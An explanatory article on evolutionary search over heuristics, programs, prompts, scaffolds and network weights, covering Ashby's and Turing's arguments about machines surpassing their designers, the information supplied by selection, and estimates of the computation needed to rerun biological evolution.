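# Evolutionary search over reasoning methods: can it produce machines that outperform their designers?

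## What does it mean to evolve a way of reasoning?

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods loosely modelled on natural selection. A program keeps a set of attempted solutions, makes altered copies of them, tests the copies and builds on those that do well. Engineers have used such methods since the 1960s, mostly for design and scheduling problems. The more ambitious use is to evolve the method a machine uses to solve problems, in the hope that the result will be better than anything the people who set up the search could have written. Alan Turing and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued around 1950 that a machine might surpass its maker. Searching for such methods became practical for a wide range of problems only after 2023, when researchers began to let language models write the changes.

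The search evolves a reasoning procedure, which is the changeable part of a system that determines how it gets from a problem to an answer. The procedure can be a one-line rule for choosing a move in a game or the billions of numbers inside a neural network. The term doesn't imply that the machine thinks as a person does.

### The loop

Nearly all evolutionary searches follow the same steps.

1. Start with a few candidates, that is, versions of whatever is to evolve. Together they form the population.
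2. Choose some of them as parents, usually those with better scores.
3. Mutate each parent: change something in it to make a new candidate.
4. Run each new candidate through the evaluator, a test that returns a score. The score on which the search acts is the candidate's fitness.
5. Decide which candidates stay in the population. This decision and the choice of parents together make up selection.
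6. Go back to the choice of parents, and stop when the budget runs out or a candidate is good enough.

A small game illustrates the loop. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. For piles of one to twelve counters, the player to move can force a win from every size except four, eight and twelve. The evaluator gives a rule one point for each of the nine winnable piles on which the rule picks a winning move. The piles are small enough that a program can check a move by playing out every continuation. The search starts with four rules.

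| Rule | Piles on which it picks a winning move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 3 |
| Take 2 (or the last counter) | 1, 2, 6, 10 | 4 |
| Take as many as allowed | 1, 2, 3, 7, 11 | 5 |
| Take 1 from an odd pile, 2 from an even pile | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 6 |

In the first generation, the two best rules become parents. One mutation adds an exception to the odd-even rule, "take everything if three or fewer remain", and the new rule scores 7. Another changes the greedy rule so that it plays as before on piles of up to three but takes 1 from larger piles. This rule scores 5, no better than its parent. The four best candidates, which score 7, 6, 5 and 5, stay, and "take 1" and "take 2" drop out.

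In the second generation, the rules with 7 and 6 points are the parents. One child adds another exception, "take 3 from a pile of seven", and scores 8. The other child swaps "odd" and "even" in the original odd-even rule, which leaves it right on a pile of one and wrong everywhere else. It scores 1 and is discarded. Most random changes to a working rule make it worse, as this swap did, so evolutionary searches tend to need many candidates.

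Two generations have raised the best score from 6 to 8 without anyone having to know why some moves win. But the evolved rule is a patchwork that fails on piles of 11, 15, 19 and 23. The principle behind the game is to leave the opponent a multiple of four, so the rule "divide the pile by four and take the remainder" scores 9 and works on a pile of any size. On the nine winnable piles between 13 and 23, the patchwork gets 6 right and the remainder rule gets all 9. This is a held-out test, meaning a check on tasks that played no part in the search. Without one, a rule fitted to the particular test cases can look almost as good as one that works on any pile.

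Working systems use more elaborate versions of these steps. The system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps every evaluated candidate in an archive and picks parents from it at random, favoring those that score well and have few working offspring so far. A mediocre candidate can therefore still become a parent. In all such systems, people choose the starting candidates, the evaluator and the kinds of change allowed before the first generation. The allowed changes determine the search space, the set of all candidates that the search could reach. If mutations could only alter numbers in the odd-even rule, no amount of selection would produce the remainder rule.

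### Kinds of candidate

Several kinds of candidate involve a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce sentences, proofs or computer code. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text, then refine them on particular tasks and examples of good answers. A user steers the finished model with a prompt, the text it has to continue or answer. The model often runs inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that chooses the model's prompts, controls which tools it can use and combines its answers.

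The simplest thing to evolve is a heuristic, a rule of thumb like those in the counter game. Google's software for assigning computing jobs to machines leaves some capacity unused. According to a University of Virginia lecture on coding agents, Google recovers about 0.7% of its computing capacity with a heuristic evolved by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose the changes.

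Whole programs can evolve too. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved short Python functions that construct mathematical objects. *The FM Agent* (2025) credits it with establishing the cycle of generating, scoring and evolving code with a language model. Prompts evolve the same way, but the mutations rewrite plain-language instructions instead of code. The Virginia lecture describes EvoSkill, which evolves written instructions for an AI agent, sometimes with small helper programs attached. With the model unchanged, these instructions and programs raised the share of exactly correct answers from 60.6% to 67.9% on questions about a large collection of US Treasury documents.

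Zhang and colleagues, for example, evolved scaffolds to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The starting scaffold sent the paper to a language model once and returned the reply. The evolved scaffolds put the paper through several stages, with checklists and explicit decision rules.

The last kind of candidate is the network itself. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a language model in each generation, added a little random noise to all the weights of each copy, scored the copies on arithmetic puzzles and combined the noise patterns according to the scores. Each candidate is billions of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

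All of these differ from a search for a single answer. In the counter game, "take 3 from a pile of seven" is an answer for one position, while the remainder rule is a procedure that is also useful on piles nobody tested. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, distinguishes several levels between the two. Suppose the problem is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a closed loop of three or four lines. A conventional search alters the network directly, but AlphaEvolve can evolve programs that draw it. This helps because many of the best mathematical objects can be described in short code, while most mediocre ones cannot.

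One level up, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for the network. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. This is efficient because one slow, compute-heavy call to a language model yields a program that can then check millions of objects using little compute. Such a program may still be specialised to one problem, and even to one phase of work on it, because each new program starts from the best object found so far and must improve on it. The most demanding version, which Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, scores a program on a range of problem sizes in the hope that it will work for all of them. This is the nearest thing in mathematics to finding the remainder rule. They report that it is harder than searching for single objects but gave some of their most exciting results.

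### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Most machine learning uses gradient descent rather than evolution. The training program runs the network on an example, measures the error and uses calculus to work out which small change to each weight would reduce it. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next example. This is extremely efficient, but it requires an error that varies smoothly with the things being adjusted. A Python program's score doesn't, because it has no derivative with respect to a word in its code. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it can work on code, prompts and scaffolds as well as on weights. But it gets much less information from each test, often a single number for a whole candidate.

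For weights the boundary is thinner than the names suggest. The update that Qiu and colleagues use is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + a\,\frac{s_1 z_1 + s_2 z_2 + \dots + s_N z_N}{N}$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $N$ for the number of noisy copies, $z_1$ for the noise in the first copy, $s_1$ for that copy's score relative to the average (and so on for the other copies), and $a$ for the size of the step. Noise that went with an above-average score moves the weights in its own direction, and noise that went with a poor score moves them the opposite way. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an update of this form estimates the slope of a slightly blurred version of the score. It is gradient ascent by trial and error, and nothing comparable holds when a language model rewrites a paragraph of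 instructions.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and eventually receives a reward, and the training program makes the actions that led to the reward more probable. For neural networks it usually does this by gradient descent, so reinforcement learning and gradient descent overlap. In the counter game, reinforcement learning would vary single moves and try to identify which of them led to the win. An evolutionary search would vary the rule, let it play whole games and compare the totals. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) says that evolution evaluates whole "patterns of life", while reinforcement learning strengthens a single action. Salimans and colleagues worked out that the random error in a standard reinforcement-learning update grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the task, while the error in the evolutionary update does not. Evolution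 should therefore become more competitive on long tasks where the only feedback comes at the end, although it gives up any information about which step was good.

Researchers have not settled how the two compare in practice. Qiu and colleagues tested a small model on the puzzles, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. It got 37.3% right after evolutionary training and at most 14.8% after GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on the same model with the same evolutionary code but a different implementation of GRPO. They got 53.0% with evolution and 56.4% with GRPO, so the earlier gap of more than twenty points was probably due more to the GRPO baseline than to evolution. Across two models and four tasks, they found that GRPO scored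 higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by about four points or less, but once by 22.

Abdi and colleagues also found that as evolutionary training continued, one model lost about 10% of its best score on an unrelated test of common sense, while its score held steady under GRPO. Both models were small, and only one was tested for forgetting, on one pair of tasks, so the result is a reason for caution but isn't conclusive. As of January 2026, Abdi and colleagues describe the standard methods for refining language models as exclusively gradient-based. Evolution has a clearer advantage where gradients do not exist.

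### Three senses of outperforming the designer

The designers of an evolutionary search are the people who wrote its starting candidates, its evaluator and its loop. The claim that the search can outperform them has at least three meanings:

- (a) the search finds a result that the designer could not find;
- (b) the evolved procedure does a task better than the designer does it;
- (c) the evolved system is better than the designer at making improved systems.

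To support the claim about results, (a), someone has to check that the result is correct and that it is new. It is harder to establish what people could have found without the search. A new record is much better evidence if specialists had attacked the problem for decades with good software of their own. If nobody had worked on it for long, the record shows only that people had not bothered. Georgiev and colleagues matched the best known solution in most of their 67 problems and improved on it in several, but they concede that experts could probably have reached some of the improvements with more traditional methods. It also matters how much of the work people did. Georgiev and colleagues say preparation usually took up to a few hours per problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the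 constraints and rewards that would guide the search to valid solutions. Experts who do that much work deserve part of the credit for the result.

Testing claim (b), about doing a task, requires giving the designer and the evolved procedure the same fresh tasks, with the same time and tools. Published experiments more often compare the evolved procedure with a program that people wrote. In the paper-review task, the best evolved scaffolds of Zhang and colleagues predicted 71% of decisions correctly on held-out papers (the median of five runs), against 63% for a reviewing program built by hand. This comparison doesn't show how well the designers themselves would have predicted the decisions. Programs have already outperformed their designers at some tasks without evolution. Those that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves became stronger than any human player, although the chess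 programs cannot design a chess program. As Zhang and colleagues point out, people designed the learning method these programs used, and it stayed fixed throughout.

That gap separates (b) from (c). To support the claim about making improved systems, one would give a designer and an evolved system the same starting system and budget, let each improve it, and compare the two results on a held-out test. The part of a system that proposes changes is its improver, and in most evolutionary searches the improver never evolves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in methods that improve prompts, researchers write the improving code once, and that this code limits what the search can do from then on. If the improver can change, researchers can measure whether it gets better at improving systems. Zhang and colleagues propose a score for this called improvement@k, which is the gain in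 test performance from a given starting system to the best of up to k new versions that the improver produces.

Given 50 attempts to improve a program that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, the original improver achieved a median gain of zero. Improvers that had evolved on other tasks achieved a gain of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting program scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. The experiment also compared the evolved improvers with the deliberately simple one they descended from. Claim (c) depends on how a human engineer would have done with the same 50 attempts, which the experiment did not test.

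## How can a machine end up better than its designer?

All three claims face the old objection that a machine can contain no more than its maker put into it. The best-known version comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, who published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever" to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of papers by Ashby, points out that the Argument from Design, which infers a God from the order in nature, depends on the same principle.

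"Put in" can mean that everything a machine does follows from how people built it and what it received afterwards. That is true, but it would also be true of a machine that outplayed every human. It can also mean that the designer must already have known whatever the machine produces, which is false even for simple programs. A beginner can write a program that finds the millionth prime number, 15,485,863, without knowing the answer beforehand. But the beginner did know the method, and Lovelace said only that people must know how to give the order. The harder question is whether a machine can end up with a better method than its designer gave it.

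### Ashby's chess player

In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, Ashby asked whether a machine could acquire a better strategy than its designer's. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), an extract from an article by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already remarked that a chess machine might well defeat its programmer. Shannon's machine would look several moves ahead and judge the resulting positions with a formula that the programmer had written. It would win because it calculated fast and made no slips. Ashby excluded wins of this kind because they show only that the machine is quick. The programmer could choose the same moves with enough paper and patience.

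A machine can't outperform its designer if the designer dictates its strategy. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, an encyclopedia entry on Ashby's idea, gives the example of a programmer who lists all the good moves, which leaves the computer no better than the programmer. Ashby's solution was to use a random source. Random numbers can pick moves that the designer would never have considered. A more powerful use is to let them set the criteria for judging positions, such as how many pawns a bishop is worth in chess. All players rely on such criteria because none can follow every line of play to its end. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared game-playing machines to expert but limited human players, whose strategic evaluations are never complete and can therefore be improved.

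Random criteria are nearly all bad, so the machine has to test them in games and use the results to decide which to keep. Suppose a chess program judges positions with ten numbers that its designer guessed. It changes one number at random, plays 200 games against the old version and keeps the change if the new version wins clearly more often. After thousands of trials, the numbers may be far better than the guesses. The designer supplied the rules of chess, the random source and the instruction to keep what wins, but not the final numbers, and may be unable to say why they work.

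This is the loop from the counter game, and Ashby noticed its likeness to evolution early. Entries from 1951 in the index to his journal, ashby.info's *Chess*, describe both chess and evolution as an "information amplifier". In another note from that year, he warns that eliminating wrong moves may eliminate too much. A test that judged each move by its immediate effect would reject a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate several moves later. Judging moves by the result of the whole game avoids this mistake but takes much longer.

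According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby concluded that the true designer of such a machine is its builder combined with the environment that sends it information. On this view, the old principle is right that nothing comes from nothing, but wrong to assume that everything in the machine comes from its builder.

### Intelligence as the power to select

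Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) extends the argument from chess to problems in general. He proposed that solving any problem comes down to selecting something suitable from a range of possibilities, and that producing the possibilities is trivial. His example is the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. If each of its 13 symbols could be any of 50 letters and signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby treated the left and right turns of an air molecule after each collision as binary digits, and calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false variation of it. Ashby wrote that a child who learns mathematics becomes "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false ones.

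Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. He compared the critic who makes this objection to a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine could ever amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running. He creates no energy, but uses a little of his own to release the much larger amount in the coal.

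Selection can also work in two stages. Someone who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection by choosing Green. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection. The one-bit choice directed this larger selection, but the other 14.6 bits came from the directory, which other people compiled, just as the stoker's extra power comes from the coal. In a later paper, *What Is an Intelligent Machine?*, Ashby stated that people and computers alike can select better than chance only as a result of information they have received and processed. An intelligence amplifier therefore needs a supply of information, which the evaluator provides in an evolutionary search.

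Ashby had built a small machine on this plan, the Homeostat. It had four electrical units, each connected to the others and each with a needle that was supposed to stay in the centre. Whenever the needles failed to settle there, the machine switched to new internal settings that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, and it kept switching until they settled. There were about 300,000 possible combinations of settings, and Ashby had not worked out in advance which would be stable.

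Ashby's general proof shows that if such a machine comes to rest, its resting state meets the designer's criterion, but it doesn't show that the machine will come to rest. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook page on his work, criticizes his book *Design for a Brain* on related grounds, noting that some physical systems move through nearly all their possible states and never settle.

A search that is certain to succeed may still take far too long. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand settings, each with a hundred possible values. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to test even at a million per microsecond. If a test can judge each setting separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. He thought real problems usually fall between these extremes.

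### How much information does selection supply?

Finding one particular candidate among 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no questions, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. In general, keeping $k$ candidates out of $N$ supplies at most

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{k}\ \text{bits.}$$

Keeping the best of 1,024 candidates therefore supplies at most 10 bits of information, keeping the better half supplies at most 1, and keeping all of them supplies none. Selection supplies less information if the test is noisy and sometimes picks the wrong winner, or if everyone already expected the winning candidate to win.

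Picking the best of 1,024 candidates supplies only ten bits of information, about as much as two random letters of the alphabet. Adding candidates to a single round improves the result only slowly. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,024 will typically lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Doubling the information to 20 bits takes more than a million candidates, and the best of those will typically lie only about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. A single round would need about 10³⁰ candidates to supply 100 bits, but ten generations that each keep the best of 1,024 can supply up to that much in 10,240 tests, provided that later changes do not undo earlier gains.

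In the counter game, we can trace where the bits come from. Suppose a program fills a table with a random legal move for each pile from one to twelve. The chance that the table has a winning move for all nine winnable piles is 1 in 4,374, so selecting such a table takes about 12 bits. The evaluator supplies those bits by playing out the continuations. Anyone who has read the rules can write that evaluator without suspecting that multiples of four matter.

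Running the evaluator can show people some consequences of their own rules that they did not know. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but nobody knows what most of those moves are. A defender of Lovelace could object that the evaluator adds nothing, because the rules already determine which moves win. This is correct in a strict mathematical sense, since the output of a program with no outside input follows logically from the program, and even a random source adds only random digits. But a test can also measure something outside the computer, such as the yield of a chemical reaction or the result of a game against a human opponent, and that information is new even in the strict sense.

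Either way, the information concerns only what the evaluator tests, so even a perfect score does not make a held-out test unnecessary.

### Recognising a better answer and producing one

All this assumes that recognising a better answer is easier than producing one. If writing a test were as hard as writing the answer, a designer who could write the test would have little use for the search.

The premise clearly holds for packing circles. Suppose the task is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate consists of 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. A program checks that each circle lies inside the square, which takes four comparisons per circle, and that the centres of each of the 325 pairs are at least as far apart as their two radii combined. Then it adds up the radii.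 These steps require only school geometry and take a computer a fraction of a second. Finding a good packing is much harder, because enlarging one circle means moving its neighbours, and many mediocre arrangements can't be improved by any small change. Selection requires only a way to tell which of two packings is better, not a proof that no better packing exists, which is often very difficult to find.

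Computer scientists have a formal version of this gap between checking a solution and producing one. They call a large class of problems NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of them. Most of them believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Long experience supports this belief, but nobody has proved it.

It is much less clear that the premise holds for philosophy. Most philosophers today reject the ontological argument for the existence of God, which Anselm of Canterbury set out in the eleventh century, but they still disagree about which step is wrong. Software can do part of the checking. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used theorem-proving programs to confirm that the conclusion of Kurt Gödel's modern version, as amended by Dana Scott, follows from its premises. But someone still has to decide whether to accept those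 premises. That requires spotting counterexamples and words that change their meaning partway through, which takes much the same skills as writing good philosophy.

Evolutionary search might improve philosophical reasoning, but this is doubtful. In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed in three pages that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Most philosophers accepted his counterexamples, though hardly any had thought of one themselves, so recognising a good objection was easier than inventing it. When judging a whole argument, however, an evaluator can easily reward the wrong things. Keeping the best of 1,024 philosophical essays still supplies up to 10 bits of information, but about what the evaluator favours, so the search will produce sounder arguments or more confident prose depending on which the evaluator rewards.

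It also matters how quickly and safely each candidate can be tested. Ashby hoped to apply his amplifier to society, and his example was a goal of fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. An official could check these conditions by counting, but each trial of an economic policy takes years, and people have to live through the failures. Ashby proposed searching in a model first, as astronomers did when they calculated Neptune's position before anyone looked for it with a telescope. Testing in a model is faster and safer, but the results are only as good as the model, and nobody has a model of an economy that is nearly as accurate as Newton's laws are for a planet.

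### Has the designer already done the hard part?

Even where checking is easy, a critic can object that whoever wrote the test and chose the search space did the hard part, and that the search only fills in the details. The same arithmetic can show how far this is true. Suppose that about one candidate in a billion in a very broad space would meet the goal. Finding one takes about 30 bits of selection. If a designer who understands the problem narrows the space until one candidate in 1,024 meets the goal, the designer has supplied 20 of those bits and the search supplies the last 10. By this count, the designer did two thirds of the selecting and saved roughly a billion tests.

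Ashby would not have disputed this. He listed knowledge from similar problems among the things that shorten a search, and compared it to starting partway to the goal. According to ashby.info, he noted in his journal in 1961 that knowing the goal, and especially intermediate goals, can cut the time "fabulously". Some such help is necessary because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

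The designer often deserves much of the credit, and sometimes nearly all of it. A test that compares each answer with a key already contains the solution. A search space that contains only small variations on a good design can yield only small improvements, and a search cannot select for a quality that doesn't affect the score.

The designer may still have been unable to supply the remaining bits. In the example, the designer has 1,024 candidates left and no idea which one works. Bits measure how far someone has narrowed the possibilities, but they are a bad measure of difficulty, because even if the first 20 come from a textbook, the last 10 may be too hard for anyone alive to work out.

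In 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that after eight or ten hours of play, his checkers program had learned to play better than he could. He had given it the rules and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter, without specifying how much each feature should count or whether it was good or bad. The program's learning method was not evolutionary, but the division of labour was the same. Samuel chose the features, and the results of play determined how to use them. Choosing the features was arguably the hard part, but knowing them didn't make Samuel as good a player as the program.

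Researchers can study how much credit belongs to the designer and how much to the evolutionary search in recent systems by running the same search space with and without the evolutionary part. The designer's share can also change. Turing wanted to reduce it in 1950, when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and then educating it. A search could even write some of its own tests, but it would need a way to tell good tests from bad ones. Eventually, either a person must decide what counts as better or the environment must determine it, as in biology, where Ashby noted that the problems all come down to survival.

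## What does biological evolution show, and what would it cost to repeat?

Biology is the one known case in which variation and selection produced good reasoners without anyone writing the selection test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took it as a model for building a thinking machine. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wanted a faster method than writing it by hand, because he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and sixty people working at that pace would need about fifty years, even if they discarded nothing.

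Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that the program could be short. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

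Turing hoped that an intelligent experimenter could improve machine designs faster than evolution would, for two reasons. Survival is a slow way to find out which of two designs is better, and the experimenter should be able to tell sooner. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because after finding the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that would fix it.

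### The argument from evolution

Later writers used the comparison to argue that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a short version in 2010:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

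The second step is that engineers should manage at least as well as evolution did, because they have some foresight and evolution had none. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, where birds, bats and insects showed, long before anyone built an aircraft, that things heavier than air can fly.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two arguments that this reasoning treats as one. The first is that intelligence can't be very hard to find, since a blind process found it, and that engineers will therefore find it by some method of their own. This argument requires a good deal of optimism about engineers, which evolution doesn't support. With enough of that optimism, the argument doesn't need evolution at all, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that evolution had failed to solve. The second argument is that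 engineers will run evolution itself on computers fast enough to match the natural process. That depends on computing power, which people can at least try to estimate.

Even if one of these arguments works, it shows only that evolutionary search could produce a machine as good as people, not one that outperforms its designers. But nothing suggests that human reasoning is the limit. As Shulman and Bostrom note, greater intelligence often requires an animal to use more energy and mature more slowly, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits. A computer doesn't have to find food or survive to adulthood, so a search on computers might continue past the point where these disadvantages stopped natural selection.

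### Could it have been luck?

Shulman and Bostrom argue that, because of an observation selection effect, we can't infer how likely intelligence is to evolve just from the fact that it evolved here. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks how likely it is lives on a planet where it evolved. Treating our own case as evidence that it is likely is like surveying only lottery winners and concluding that buying a ticket is a good way to get rich.

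Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know the setup and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so you should be about 99% sure of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours the outcome with more people, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn anything about your room. This exactly cancels the evidence from your room and leaves the odds even.

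The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because then there would be far more beings in our position. In the example above, it multiplies the odds by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom concede that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we give that idea any initial probability above zero. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to the assumption. However, he gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role because he worries about selection effects and the complexity of evolution, and he puts more weight on the argument that people could simulate a brain in detail.

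### What the record of life can still tell us

Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from the fact that we did. But we can still learn from features of life that observers didn't need in order to exist, such as echolocation. Intelligent beings could live on a planet without bats or dolphins. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it here makes the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure.

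The same reasoning applies to animals that evolved intelligence independently of us. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved without octopuses or crows, so these animals are evidence that evolving learning and tool use from a simple nervous system isn't extraordinarily hard.

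The evidence covers only the middle of the path. All these animals inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, so neurons themselves could have been a fluke. (Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, though some biologists have since argued that comb jellies evolved theirs separately.) The ancestor may also have had some hidden feature that made large brains possible later. At the other end of the path, no other living species reasons as people do. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three explanations that fit the facts:

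- human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily;
- the last step, from animals like chimpanzees and crows to people, is hard;
- luck gave the common ancestor a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last step to it is hard, because the first species to take that step may prevent others from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom attribute the extinction of all other hominids to humans.

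Timing puts a rough limit on the number of lucky steps. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who succeed. One lock might take 100 hours on average and another a million years. In the successful attempts, each typically took about a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spent much longer on either ran out of time. So the time a hard step took is almost no evidence of how hard it was.

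The number of hard steps does leave a trace. The chance of completing $n$ of them within a time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Intelligent life appeared on Earth after about 4.5 billion years, and the planet will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion, so about 80% of the available time had passed. Among planets that complete all the steps in time, the share that finish this early is therefore about

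$$0.8^{\,n}$$

The chance is 21% for seven steps, which matches Hanson's figure, about 1% for twenty, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. We can therefore be fairly confident that evolution didn't need hundreds of hard steps. By the same reasoning, at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But a single step could still be extremely unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter used much the same dates to argue that intelligence probably takes more time to evolve than most planets have. If it usually evolved quickly, he reasoned, we should expect to have appeared long ago. The evidence from animals is more encouraging for someone who wants to evolve a reasoning machine, because engineers can skip the origin of life and start with artificial neurons. However, they cannot be sure that artificial neurons include everything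 that matters about real ones.

### The computing bill

Suppose that evolution wasn't a fluke and someone wanted to rerun it on a computer. Testing a candidate would mean simulating its brain, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to account for all other animals. Humans barely affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

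The computation needed per neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations to simulate one neuron for one second. The most detailed models need about ten billion, while models that treat groups of neurons together may need as few as one per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and Bostrom repeated this range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the year. The low end looks like a mistake, because the inputs Shulman and Bostrom list give 10³⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ in total.

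Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Since tiny animals have always vastly outnumbered large ones, she took the nematode, a small worm, as the average animal and assumed a population of 10²¹. She credited each worm with 10,000 operations per second:

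$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Sempere objects that Cotra's total includes the computation for the brains but not for the world around them. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network, and a simulated worm needs something to sense. He doesn't know how detailed that world would have to be, and the total could depend heavily on it. He mentions a weather and climate supercomputer that performs 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Running it for the whole 10¹⁶ seconds would add less than a hundred-millionth to Cotra's total. But a weather model contains no food, predators or mates, and simulating a world detailed enough to include them could take far more computation than simulating the brains.

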